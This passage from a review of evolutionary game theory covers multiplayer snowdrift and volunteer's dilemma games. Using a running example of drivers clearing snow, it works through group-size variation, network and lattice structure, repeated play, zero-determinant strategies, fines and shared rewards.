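When two shovellers are needed, a driver alone wastes 0.3 if he shovels. Variation in group size therefore raises the tipping point. At first it also raises the coexistence point, but at a variance of 20 too few groups are of a size where a second shoveller makes the difference, and cooperation dies out. It would survive if c/b were slightly lower, below about 0.58. Broom and colleagues also find that variation has mixed effects in threshold games. If the threshold exceeds the average number of companions, variation helps cooperators when they are rare, because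 only unusually large groups are likely to succeed.

### Casual groups

Broom and colleagues choose a distribution of group sizes for convenience. Fontanari and Santos derive theirs from a model of casual groups, the short-lived groups that people form on pavements and playgrounds and some monkeys form to sleep. Members leave a group at a fixed rate and become isolates, who join other isolates or existing groups at another fixed rate. Groups form and dissolve much faster than players change strategy, so each player's payoff is an average over all the group sizes.

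The distribution of group sizes depends on the ratio of the joining rate to the leaving rate and on which groups isolates join. Fontanari and Santos consider three cases: isolates join only other isolates, so no group has more than two members; they join every group at the same rate; or they join each group at a rate proportional to its size. The second case fits data on pedestrians, playgroups and shoppers.

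Casual groups can eliminate defectors altogether. Suppose everybody cooperates. A cooperator gets b minus c times the average of 1/n. A single defector gets b in every group except when alone, when he gets nothing. If p₁ is the share of groups that consist of one person, the defector does worse when

c × (average of 1/n) < b × p₁.

If no one is ever alone, p₁ is 0 and the condition fails, so a defector can always invade.

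Fontanari and Santos found that when groups attract isolates in proportion to their size, cooperators take over whenever c/b is below 6/π² (about 0.608), even if the average group is arbitrarily large. The running example, with c/b = 0.6, is just below this limit. At c/b = 0.8, the stable share of cooperators falls as the average group size increases but levels off at about 2.6%, whereas with a fixed group size it would fall to zero.

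This result depends on how one averages over group sizes. Fontanari and Santos's main model first draws a size, giving every group equal weight, and then fills the group with random players. But larger groups contain more people. If half of all groups are isolates and half are pairs, two thirds of the people are in pairs. Fontanari and Santos also consider this alternative, in which sizes count in proportion to the number of people who experience them, and the condition becomes simply c/b < p₁. For c/b = 0.6, the average group size must then stay below a limit in all three cases:

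| Which groups isolates join | Limit on average group size, groups weighted equally | Limit on average group size, people weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Only other isolates | 1.57 | 1.40 |
| Any group, at the same rate | 2.10 | 1.55 |
| Larger groups more often, in proportion to size | no limit | 1.85 |

Weighting people equally better fits the assumption that players move between groups, since a moving player spends more time in the group sizes that hold more people. Broom and colleagues also average this way. With this weighting, casual groups still allow cooperators to take over, but only where many people are alone, and cooperation no longer survives in arbitrarily large groups.

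Group size is random in all of these models, but Hansen and Chalub let players choose it. One player at a time decides how many others to invite, and cooperators and defectors may prefer different numbers. In games of up to four players, with the payoffs for each size held fixed, they could turn coexistence into a tipping point just by changing how many players each type invites. The payoffs alone are therefore not enough to predict the outcome when players also choose the group size.

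## Cooperation on lattices and networks

So far, players have been grouped at random. In practice, people and animals keep meeting the same neighbours. Theorists represent this by placing players on a lattice (a regular grid) or on a network whose links join the players who interact. Players earn payoffs only from games with their neighbours and, in most models, copy only their neighbours.

### Two players on a lattice

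A lattice can sustain cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, where they would die out in a well-mixed population. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that in the two-player snowdrift game a lattice often reduces cooperation instead. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert 2004), a tutorial that accompanies their paper, describes the experiment. Each lattice site holds one cooperator or defector. When a site is updated, neighbours who earned more than the occupant can take it over, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In a well-mixed population this rule leads to the replicator equation, so any departure from the usual coexistence point comes from the lattice.

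On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, the share of cooperators was slightly higher than in a well-mixed population when the cost was low, and lower when the cost was medium or high. At the highest costs, cooperators died out on the lattice, although some would have survived in a well-mixed population.

The running example shows why. Suppose each driver plays a separate two-player game with each of four neighbours, with b = 1 and c = 0.6. With j cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns 1.6 + 0.3j in total and a defector earns j. Along a straight front between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, the cooperators earn 2.5 and the defectors 1, so the cooperators advance. But they advance unevenly, which leaves some defectors with cooperators on three sides. Those defectors earn 3, more than any cooperator can.

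In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators also face defectors in notches, but a cooperator without cooperating neighbours loses c in every game, so only compact clusters survive. In the snowdrift game, the best reply is to do the opposite of one's neighbours. A lone cooperator earns 1.6 while the defectors around it earn 1 each, so cooperators can live scattered among defectors. In EvoLudo's simulations, blocks of cooperators break up into thin, branching filaments with long edges, and every defector along an edge benefits from a cooperator's work.

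The lone cooperator also does worse than he would in a large well-mixed population. He earns 4(b − c) and each of his four neighbours earns b from him, so he earns more than they do only if c/b is below 0.75, whereas in the well-mixed population c/b only has to be below 1.

### How the result depends on the way players revise

Hauert and Doebeli's finding contradicted a 1996 report by Killingback and Doebeli that a lattice promotes cooperation in the hawk-dove game, which is equivalent to the two-player snowdrift game. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, traced such contradictions to differences in games, networks and update rules, the rules by which players change strategy. Killingback and Doebeli had used unconditional imitation, in which a player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than the player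 did. Hauert and Doebeli had used the replicator rule, in which a player compares its earnings with those of one random neighbour and, if the neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.

The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reports the point at which a lattice with eight neighbours switches from raising cooperation to lowering it as the cost increases. Converted to the costs used here, with b = 1, this happens at about c = 0.26 under the replicator rule and c = 0.82 under unconditional imitation. In the running example, where c = 0.6, the lattice therefore lowers cooperation under the replicator rule and raises it under unconditional imitation.

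In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho and colleagues repeated Hauert and Doebeli's study with a third rule, under which players choose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves. Cooperation survived at costs close to b. It was more common than in a well-mixed population when the cost was large, and less common when the cost was small.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks*, reproduced both sets of simulations and then covered the whole range of two-player snowdrift payoffs. Averaged over that range, cooperation was lower than in a well-mixed population under the replicator rule, the same under best replies, and higher under unconditional imitation. Under best replies, lattices, random networks and networks with a few highly connected players all gave almost the same level of cooperation.

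When players choose best replies, the outcome changes in steps as the cost c rises. With eight neighbours and c = 0.6, a player does better by cooperating if at most four of them cooperate. The same cut-off applies for every cost between about 0.55 and 0.67, so the outcome stays the same over that range.

EvoLudo describes the harmful effect of space on cooperation in the snowdrift game as very robust, because it persists on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, whether players revise their strategies one at a time or all together. Those checks do not vary the update rule, which matters most. Hauert's tutorial reports that timing can also matter. When players may cooperate with any probability, the lattice promotes cooperation if they revise one at a time and inhibits it if they revise together.

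### Placing group games on a network

In the n-player game, a network has to determine who forms a group. *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2012) uses a common construction in which every player is the centre of one group, made up of that player and all his neighbours. A player with z neighbours therefore plays z + 1 games, one centred on himself and one on each neighbour. If everyone has four neighbours, each player plays five games in groups of five, and his success is the sum of the five payoffs.

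In this construction a player shares several groups with the same neighbour, which puts a lone cooperator at a disadvantage. With m = 1 the cooperator earns 5(b − c), and a neighbour earns b in each group they share. If neighbours share s of the cooperator's groups on average, the cooperator earns more than their average payoff only if c/b < 1 − s/5.

| Who meets whom | Groups shared with a neighbour, on average | Lone cooperator is ahead if c/b is below |
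|---|---|---|
| Ring, each player linked to the two nearest on each side | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Large random network, four links each | 2 | 0.60 |
| Infinite well-mixed population | 0 | 1 |

Cooperators face this same disadvantage in small populations, but here it appears in a population of any size. According to the earlier formula for finite populations, a lone cooperator on the ring is no better off than in a well-mixed population of about 7, and one on the random network is no better off than in a well-mixed population of 11.

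Santos and colleagues simulated 1,000 players on a regular network with four links each. The players compared total payoffs with a random neighbour under the Fermi rule. With cooperators placed at random, selection favoured them at low shares only for c/b up to about 0.3, which matches the table's value for the ring. The population eventually reached nearly full cooperation below that value and mostly ended in full defection above it. A well-mixed population would settle at about 51% cooperators for c/b = 0.15 and 21% for c/b = 0.6, whereas on the ring everyone ends up cooperating at 0.15 and no one does at 0.6.

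Cooperation rises to 100% at low cost, even though selection favours a mixture of cooperators and defectors when cooperators are placed at random. Santos and colleagues followed a population at c/b = 0.15 that started with 70% cooperators. The share of cooperators fell at first, as isolated cooperators disappeared, and links between cooperators and defectors became rare. The share grew again once most of the remaining cooperators had cooperating neighbours to share the work with.

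### Random networks and the cooperator threshold

Santos's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations* (2012), extends the simulations to random networks in which everyone still has four links. On these networks, the share of cooperators declines smoothly with cost when m = 1.

The outcome depends on how cooperators are arranged on the network. At c/b = 0.7, randomly placed cooperators decline whatever their share of the population. If each cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour, selection instead leads to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Two linked cooperators do better than a lone one because they share the cost in two of their groups. With b = 1, a lone cooperator earns 1.5 and its defecting neighbours earn 2 each. Two linked cooperators earn 2.2 each, while their defecting neighbours still earn 2.

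Because the arrangement of strategies changes as players copy one another, Santos measured the gradient of selection during the simulations and averaged it over many runs. *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) applied a measure of this kind to the two-player prisoner's dilemma. It found that the game gains a coexistence point on networks where everyone has the same number of links, and a tipping point on networks where the number of links is very unequal.

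For the snowdrift game on random networks, Santos found the same kinds of rest points as in a well-mixed population, but at different cooperator fractions. At c/b = 0.6, the well-mixed tipping points are 0.10 for m = 2 and 0.24 for m = 3. On the random network, both fell to about one cooperator in 1,000. For high thresholds, the coexistence point also rose, and the population spent most of its time in full cooperation.

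Small clusters make such a start possible. Suppose at least two of five players must shovel, c = 0.6, and three cooperators sit in a row among defectors. The middle cooperator earns 1.6 in total from its five groups, while each of its defecting neighbours earns 1. The two at the ends earn only 0.6 each, so the cluster is still at risk. In a large well-mixed population, however, three cooperators would almost never meet, and each would lose 0.3 per game.

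*Dynamics of N-person snowdrift games in structured populations*, the 2012 journal article on this work, concludes that networks where every node has the same number of links improve the chances of reaching stable cooperation. This holds at moderate costs. The thesis also shows that the critical c/b is lower on the random network than in a well-mixed population, most visibly for m = 2. The network makes cooperation easier to start but less able to survive a high cost.

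### Players with many links

Real social networks contain a few people with very many contacts. Santos represented them with scale-free networks, which grow by adding players who prefer to link to those who already have many links. This produces a few hubs, which tend to be linked to one another.

A hub takes part in many games, so its total payoff can be large whichever strategy it uses. Santos works through a simple case with two linked hubs, each connected to its own players, called leaves. The first hub cooperates while its leaves defect, which is the worst position for a cooperator when m = 1. The second hub defects while its leaves cooperate, which is the best position for a defector. The second hub's leaves copy it because of its high payoff, so it loses the cooperators it was exploiting. The only cooperator left in its groups is the first hub, which belongs to two of them, so the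 second hub then earns 2b.

The first hub still earns b − c in every group. If it belongs to ten groups and c = 0.6, it earns 4, while the second hub and all the leaves earn at most 2. The first hub's strategy then spreads to its own leaves, the second hub and finally the second hub's leaves. A cooperating hub with ten groups can start this process whenever c/b is below 0.8.

The position of the first cooperators strongly affects whether cooperation spreads. At c/b = 0.9, cooperators placed at random on a scale-free network decline whatever their share of the population. When Santos placed them preferentially on well-connected players, a slight preference produced a tipping point near a 25% share, and a stronger one let cooperators increase at every share.

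In the full simulations with m = 1, the population had two coexistence points. If the hubs defected, a small share of cooperators survived among players with intermediate numbers of links. If the hubs cooperated, nearly everyone else did too, except for a few defectors among the leaves. With m = 2 or 3 and a high cost, the population instead had a single tipping point between full defection and full cooperation. Cooperation could then take over at costs where a well-mixed population would always end in defection.

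### A limit on the cost that one cooperator can bear

*Effects of cost threshold and noise in spatial snowdrift games* (Chen and Wang, 2010) studies a limit on the share of the cost that one cooperator can bear. This limit differs from the threshold m, which is a number of people. Chen and Wang object that most models let a cooperator bear any share.

A cap on individual effort and a cooperator threshold are related but different. If c = 0.6 and nobody can contribute more than 0.25, covering the full cost takes three cooperators, because two would have to contribute 0.30 each and three only 0.20. If the cost rises to 0.8, it takes four, whereas a threshold of m = 3 stays at three whatever the cost. Souza and colleagues also cap individual effort, but at c/m, so in their model the cap rises with the cost.

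In Chen and Wang's simulations on a spatial structure, cooperation changes in steps and sudden jumps as the largest share of the cost that each player can afford varies. The steps are expected, because the number of players needed to cover the cost must be a whole number. Cooperation is highest when this limit is intermediate. The amount of noise in players' choices also affects cooperation, in several different ways when the limit is moderate.

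### Threshold games in which the cost is not shared

Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, are more pessimistic about networks. They study the threshold public goods game with a fixed benefit, in which cooperators do not share the cost, so their numbers do not apply directly to the snowdrift game.

Mikkelsen and Bach simulated 300 players on random networks, rings, rings with a few long-distance links, and networks built to resemble social ones. Each player had a probability of cooperating and adjusted it after every round by comparing the average payoffs of the cooperators and defectors they had met. Most kinds of structure lowered cooperation compared with a fully mixed population. The critical c/b fell furthest where links were most local.

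Their explanation is that a clustered network behaves like a much smaller mixed population. They estimate the size of that population by counting a player's neighbours and neighbours' neighbours and dividing by one plus the clustering coefficient, the chance that two of a player's neighbours are linked to each other. For groups of five, the estimate is about 5 on a ring and 16 on a large random network, the same order as the 7 and 11 obtained above for a lone snowdrift cooperator. Across their networks, the estimate had a correlation of 0.7 with the effective size they measured.

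Mikkelsen and Bach attribute the lower cooperation to chance. The number of cooperators in a group fluctuates in a mixed population but not in one where everyone defects, so random swings can push the population below the tipping point but cannot bring it back. Players in their model also compare themselves with those they have just helped, which puts cooperators at a disadvantage in any small population. Their simulations do not separate the two causes.

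### Update rules in group games

Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, compared three update rules for groups on a lattice. He used the family of games with diminishing or increasing returns, in which every cooperator pays the full cost. The simulation drew the other members of each player's group at random from its eight neighbours. One rule resembled the replicator rule. Under the second, birth–death, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to payoff and its offspring replaces a neighbour. Under the third, death–birth, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site.

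For games with a coexistence point, the lattice lowered cooperation over a wide range of payoffs under the replicator-like rule, a smaller range under birth–death, and almost no range under death–birth. In a volunteer's dilemma with groups of five and c/b = 1/16, half of a well-mixed population volunteers. On the lattice, about a third volunteered under the replicator-like rule and more than half under the other two.

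Hauert's explanation applies to a lone cooperator on a network. Under death–birth updating, a cooperator and a defector competing for a vacant site are usually on opposite sides of it and not neighbours of each other, so the cooperator's work does little to benefit the defector.

The limits of 0.30 and 0.60 in the table above also apply only to players who compare themselves with their neighbours. A player who chooses his best reply compares the 5(b − c) he earns with the 0 he would get by quitting. On any network, he keeps working as long as c < b.

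The effect on tipping points is more consistent. In games that end with either nobody or everybody cooperating, Hauert found that the lattice let smaller initial groups of cooperators succeed under all three rules. Roca and colleagues found that networks generally helped cooperation in two-player stag hunts when players imitated, especially when neighbours were often linked to one another. But when players used best replies, a lattice could help or hurt cooperation, depending on the initial share of cooperators.

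### Networks made of groups

A hypergraph specifies the groups of players directly, because one of its links can join three or more players, whereas a network of pairwise links determines the groups only indirectly. Much recent work applies hypergraphs to games other than the snowdrift game. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (2026) uses the public goods game, and *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions* (2025) reports that group links can offset the harm that having many neighbours does to cooperation. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2025), players interact in pairs and in threes, and cooperation rises as the overlap between the pairs and the threes increases.

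These results may not carry over to snowdrift payoffs, since the lattice that helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma can harm them in the snowdrift game. A lone cooperator in the snowdrift game is at a disadvantage when groups overlap. If everybody belongs to five groups of five and no two players share more than one group, then with m = 1 the cooperator earns 5(b − c) and each of his co-players earns b. He therefore earns more than they do if c/b is below 0.80, compared with 0.60 on the random network and 0.30 on the ring. If each player belongs to only two such groups, the limit drops to 0.50, and with one group the cooperator never earns more than his co-players.

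## Repeated play, punishment and reward

The players in the models so far do not remember who helped last time, but people who share a road every winter do, and they can decide whether to help based on that. They can also fine those who stay in the car, reward those who shovel, or take another route home.

### Working together round after round

Suppose the same drivers face a new drift after every snowfall, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or five when δ = 0.8. Economists call δ the discount factor, because the same mathematics applies to players who play forever but value each round at δ times the one before. Players with a high δ are called patient.

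Amir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, study this game when one cooperator is enough. All outcomes with at least one cooperator are efficient because they give the group the same total payoff. They show that a group can sustain any of these outcomes if δ exceeds a limit, using a grim trigger strategy, in which a single violation permanently ends the agreed pattern. The limit is zero with one cooperator, highest with two, and then falls as more cooperate. It also falls as the group grows.

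Suppose the same k drivers shovel every round, and if one of them shirks, everyone else leaves him to clear the road alone in every later round. The threat is credible because one driver shovelling alone is an equilibrium of the single-round game.

With k = 1, the agreement is already an equilibrium of each round, so it requires no patience. With k of 2 or more, the others clear the road without the shirker, and he saves c/k once. In every later round he pays c instead of c/k. Shirking doesn't pay if

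δ/(1 − δ) × (c − c/k) ≥ c/k, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/k.

With two shovellers, a shirker saves 0.30 now and loses 0.30 in each later round, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5. With five, a shirker saves 0.12 now and loses 0.48 in each later round, so δ only has to be at least 0.2. This minimum doesn't depend on the benefit b or the cost c.

The limit depends on group size if the drivers draw lots for the k places in each round. It is then n/(n + k(n − 1)) for k of 2 or more. With two shovellers, it is 0.50 in a pair, 0.38 in a group of five and close to 0.33 in a very large group. Members of a larger group each shovel less often under the agreement, so having to do all the work is a heavier penalty by comparison.

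Amir and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement is for everyone to volunteer, which is efficient, treats all players alike and requires little patience. But the players must be able to see who didn't shovel. When five people normally shovel and one stops, the road still gets cleared, so the others can't tell from the result who shirked. A grim trigger strategy also punishes an honest mistake forever.

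A cooperator threshold of 2 or more makes these agreements easier to sustain, because universal defection is then an equilibrium of the single round and the group can threaten to stop shovelling altogether. If exactly m drivers shovel, each is pivotal and the agreement requires no patience. If k is larger than m, a shirker saves c/k once and then loses b − c/k per round, so the agreement holds when δ is at least c/(kb). With m = 2, three shovellers need a δ of 0.20, compared with 0.33 when m = 1, and five need 0.12, compared with 0.20. But carrying out the threat leaves everybody stuck, including those who kept their word, so they would all gain by forgiving the shirker.

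### Taking turns

The drivers can also take turns shovelling. If one shoveller is enough, having a different driver shovel alone in each round is a sequence of single-round equilibria, so the drivers need neither patience nor threats to sustain it. Over many rounds, two drivers who alternate average b − c/2 = 0.7 each, the same as if they always shovelled together and more than the 0.57 of the mixed equilibrium. They only have to agree on whose turn it is. In the volunteer's dilemma, where a second volunteer is wasted, taking turns is the only way for identical players to be both efficient and equal.

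Kloosterman and Mago (2023), in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, tested this with pairs of people under three cost rules. When both players had the same cost, most pairs took turns. When one player always had the higher cost, behaviour varied widely. Efficiency and fairness conflict in that case, because efficiency requires the player with the lower cost to volunteer every time, so the same person always bears the cost.

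Under the third rule, chance decided who had the higher cost. If whoever has the lower cost volunteers every time, the burden evens out in the long run, so the outcome is both efficient and fair. Low-cost players did volunteer more often, but the pairs coordinated less well than Kloosterman and Mago had predicted.

Riyanto and Roy's *Path of intertemporal cooperation and limits to turn-taking behavior* is the closest test of turn-taking with a threshold. Groups of three played a fixed number of rounds without communicating, and only some members had to contribute for everybody to benefit. Players with equal endowments took turns, but turn-taking was rare when it conflicted with efficiency.

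### How one player can control the others' payoffs

Triggers and turns require the whole group to follow a pattern. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma that let one player influence the result without anybody's agreement. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in the proof that equals zero. The player remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. With the right probabilities, the payoffs averaged over the whole game satisfy

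others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l,

whatever the others do. The player chooses the slope s and the baseline l, within limits. Researchers distinguish four main types:

| Type | Slope and baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | s between 0 and 1, l = payoff when nobody cooperates (0) | The others average only a fraction s of the player's payoff |
| Generous | s between 0 and 1, l = payoff when everybody cooperates (b − c/n) | The others fall short of full cooperation by only s times as much as the player does |
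| Equalizing | s = 0 | The others average l, whatever they do |
| Fair | s = 1 | The others average the same as the player |

Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, work out how this control operates in groups when the expected number of rounds is finite. After each round, the player calculates by how much it departed from the desired relation:

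E = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l − others' average payoff.

If E is positive, the player has done too well compared with the others and becomes more likely to cooperate; if it is negative, he becomes less likely to. The probability p of cooperating in the next round is given by

δp = (1 if he has just cooperated, otherwise 0) + φE − (1 − δ)p₀,

where p₀ is his probability of cooperating in the first round and φ is a positive number that sets how strongly he reacts.

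Averaging the equation over all rounds, with weight δ^t on round t, shows why this enforces the relation. The player's cooperation in each round after the first enters twice, once as "the next round" and once as "this round", and the two entries cancel. Cooperation in the first round enters only once, which accounts for exactly the term −(1 − δ)p₀, so E must average zero. The other players can change how often each outcome occurs, but they can't change this average.

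For example, take five drivers with m = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.6, and let each cooperator in a failed effort lose c/k. Let one driver play a generous strategy with s = 0.8, and let δ be 0.9 and φ be 2. He shovels in the first round and afterwards with these probabilities:

| Others who shovelled in the last round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If he shovelled too | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1 |
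| If he did not | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If the other four players always shovel, everybody gets 0.88. If one of the four always shovels and the other three never do, the fifth player averages 0.44 and the four average 0.53. If none of the four ever shovels, he averages −0.22 and they get 0. In the last two cases, their shortfall from 0.88 is 0.8 times his. He controls this ratio but not the level of the payoffs, and his generosity loses him 0.22 per round when the others never shovel.

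### What the threshold does to this control

The probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so not every slope is possible. Frieswijk and colleagues prove which ones are for thresholds between 1 and n, with b greater than c and the c/k rule for failed efforts:

- An extortionate player can enforce any slope s ≥ 1 − c/(b(n − 1)).
- A generous player can enforce any slope s ≥ 1 − cn(n − m + 1)/[(n − 1)((bn − c)(m − 1) + cn)].
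- Nobody can enforce an equalizing relation.

They prove a similar theorem for the threshold public goods game. The next table gives the smallest slopes for five players, with b = 1 and c = 0.6 in the snowdrift game and r = 3 in the public goods game. The row for m = 1 comes from Govaert and Cao.

| Threshold m | Snowdrift: extortionate | Snowdrift: generous | Public goods: extortionate | Public goods: generous |
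|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | any above 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

One can find the snowdrift limits by looking at opponents who never change their behaviour. Suppose the other four always shovel. If the fifth driver joins them, all five get 0.88. If he doesn't, he gets 1 and the others get 0.85 each. Whatever strategy he uses, their payoff is therefore at least 85% of his. The threshold m doesn't affect this result if it is 4 or less, because four shovellers are then enough to clear the road.

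Extortion thus gains little in the snowdrift game. The extortioner can earn at most about 18% more than the others, since all he can shift onto them is his share of the work. In the public goods game with r = 3, a lone defector among four contributors gets 1.44 and they get 0.84, so an extortioner can earn about 71% more. The threshold can matter in that game too, because Frieswijk and colleagues show that the extortionate slope must also exceed (m − 2)/(n − 1), which is the stricter limit when r is below n/(n − m + 1). For five players and m = 4, that means r below 2.5. In the snowdrift game, b > c ensures that this second limit is never the stricter one.

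Generous strategies are most limited by opponents who leave the group one cooperator short even when the generous player cooperates. With m = 2, these are four drivers who never shovel. If the generous player shovels alone, he gets −0.6, which is 1.48 below the payoff from full cooperation, while the others get 0, which is 0.88 below it. Their shortfall is 0.59 times his. If he stays in the car, all the shortfalls are equal, so no strategy can bring the ratio below 0.59.

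With m = 4, the worst case for a generous player is two others who always shovel and two who never do. If he joins, three people shovel without clearing the road, and the others' shortfall is 0.91 times his. One generous player can do less for the others when a task needs more people, so the only generous relations left are close to equal payoffs. With m = 1 he can clear the road by himself, so every slope is available. If failed efforts cost c/m instead of c/k, he can sacrifice less for the others, and the minimum slopes rise to 0.75 for m = 2 and 0.93 for m = 4.

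The same reasoning rules out equalizing strategies. With m = 2, four drivers who never shovel get 0 whatever the fifth does, while four who always shovel get at least 0.85, so the fifth cannot hold their average at a fixed level. When one shoveller is enough, the fifth driver can shovel if the others don't. By Govaert and Cao's general condition, he can then hold their average at any level from 0.85 to 0.88 if δ is high enough.

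Control also requires a long enough expected game. For m = 1 in the running example, Govaert and Cao's formulas require δ to be at least 0.8, or five rounds on average, for any generous or extortionate slope. A slope of 0.95 requires about 14 rounds on average, and a slope of exactly 1 is possible only if the game never ends. Frieswijk and colleagues leave open how a threshold changes the minimum δ.

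If all five drivers play the same extortionate strategy, each gets 0. When m = 1, this is never an equilibrium, because a driver who switches to shoveling in every round raises all the payoffs, including his own. If all play the same generous strategy, each gets 0.88. Govaert and Cao show that this is an equilibrium if the slope s is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 0.75 for five players. At or above that slope, a deviator can't gain while the others lose, and since the group can't average more than 0.88, he can't gain at all. The argument also holds with a threshold, and for m = 4 every generous slope a player can enforce is above 0.75.

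### Fining defectors

Unlike a trigger strategy, which punishes by withdrawing help and so hurts everybody, a fine hurts only defectors. *Altruism in multiplayer snowdrift games with threshold and punishment* (2015) compares two rules for the threshold snowdrift game, one that always fines defectors and one that fines them only when the task fails. Always fining them can maintain cooperation more effectively. Cooperators take over the population and stay there only under that rule, and only when fines are large. Larger thresholds let cooperators and defectors coexist over a wider range of conditions.

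The five drivers show why. Suppose an outside authority imposes a fine f at no cost to the players, with m = 2 and a loss of c/m for each cooperator in a failed effort:

| Fine f | Fined always: tipping point | Fined always: stable share of cooperators | Fined after failure: tipping point | Fined after failure: stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
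| 0.15 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 0.35 | none | 1 | none | 0.63 |

The two rules are almost equally good at getting cooperation started, because when cooperators are rare, nearly every task fails and both rules fine defectors. The tipping point disappears once the fine exceeds c/m, which is what a cooperator loses when the task fails. This loss falls from 0.30 for m = 2 to 0.15 for m = 4, so a smaller fine can destabilize universal defection when the threshold is higher.

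The rules have different effects once cooperation is common. A fine that applies only after failure doesn't deter a driver whose companions will clear the road anyway, so some defectors always remain. A fine that always applies deters him if it is slightly larger than the 0.12 he saves by not being the fifth shoveller. About 0.13 is enough for cooperators to take over from any point above the tipping point, after which no one is fined.

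### When cooperators have to pay for the fines

In *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) tested fines in an experiment with 320 students at Wenzhou University. The students sat in groups of five for 25 periods, and each played the two-player snowdrift game with every other member, so one shoveller did not clear the road for the whole group. After each period, cooperators could give up 1 unit to punish defectors. If at least one did, every defector in the group lost 2 units under mild punishment or 4 under severe punishment.

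When c was a third of b, the fines made cooperation more common, but severe fines did not increase it more than mild ones. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cooperators was 0.71 to 0.85 with mild fines and 0.65 to 0.89 with severe ones. Average payoffs were 3.41 to 3.56 units per period with mild fines and lower with severe ones, at 3.09 to 3.40.

When c was about 89% of b, the severity of the fine did matter. Without fines, groups most often had a single cooperator, and about a fifth had none. The most common number of cooperators was two with mild fines and three with severe ones. The mild fine raised cooperation but left players poorer than with no fines, because many kept defecting and paying the fine. Only the severe fine increased both cooperation and average payoffs.

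If a single punisher is enough to fine every defector, punishing is itself a volunteer's dilemma, and each cooperator would rather leave the punishing to another. Cooperators who do not punish are known as second-order free-riders. In a well-mixed population they earn more than punishers as long as there are defectors to punish, so they replace the punishers, the fines stop and the defectors return.

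If punishers are common enough to eliminate the defectors before dying out themselves, they have nobody left to punish and earn as much as other cooperators. Selection then neither favors nor disfavors them, so chance can reduce their numbers until defection is advantageous again.

### Sharing a reward among cooperators

A group can also pay people to help. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2015), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, add a fixed reward R that the volunteers in a group divide among themselves. The money comes from outside or from a compulsory charge on all members, which doesn't affect the dynamics because cooperators and defectors pay it alike. Their game is the volunteer's dilemma with a threshold m, in which every volunteer pays the full c. The reward adds

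R[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx)

to a volunteer's expected payoff. This is the formula for a snowdrift cooperator's expected share of the cost, with R in place of c and the opposite sign.

Without a reward, their game has the familiar tipping point and coexistence point if c/b is low enough. For five players and m = 2, the critical c/b is 0.42, the value given earlier for the threshold public goods game. Chen and colleagues put it at (m − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.25 here, but that formula gives the share of volunteers at which a player is most likely to be pivotal.

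The outcome depends on the size of the reward. If the reward is smaller than one volunteer's cost, universal defection is stable, because even a lone volunteer who collects all of it loses. If the reward is slightly larger than that cost, universal defection gives way to a stable mixture with a small share of volunteers, and a second stable mixture with more volunteers may also remain. Above a critical reward, there is only one stable mixture.

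For example, with five players, m = 3, b = 1 and c = 0.3, a population without a reward has a tipping point at 34% volunteers and a coexistence point at 66%. A reward pool of 0.31 moves the tipping point to 9% and creates a second coexistence point at 2%, where a population that started with no volunteers gets stuck. A pool of 0.33, only about a tenth more than one volunteer's cost, is enough to remove both the 2% point and the tipping point, so that every population ends at about 75%.

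In the middle regime, the share of volunteers rises slowly and then jumps as groups grow, and when groups shrink again it stays high and even increases. Without rewards, larger groups have fewer volunteers. Rewards reverse this pattern partly because Chen and colleagues measure the reward as a fixed fraction of nc, so the pool grows with the group and eventually exceeds one volunteer's cost.

Shared rewards work best when c/b is below about 0.4 and fewer than about half of the members must volunteer. The reward needed to remove the trap rises with both the cost and the threshold.

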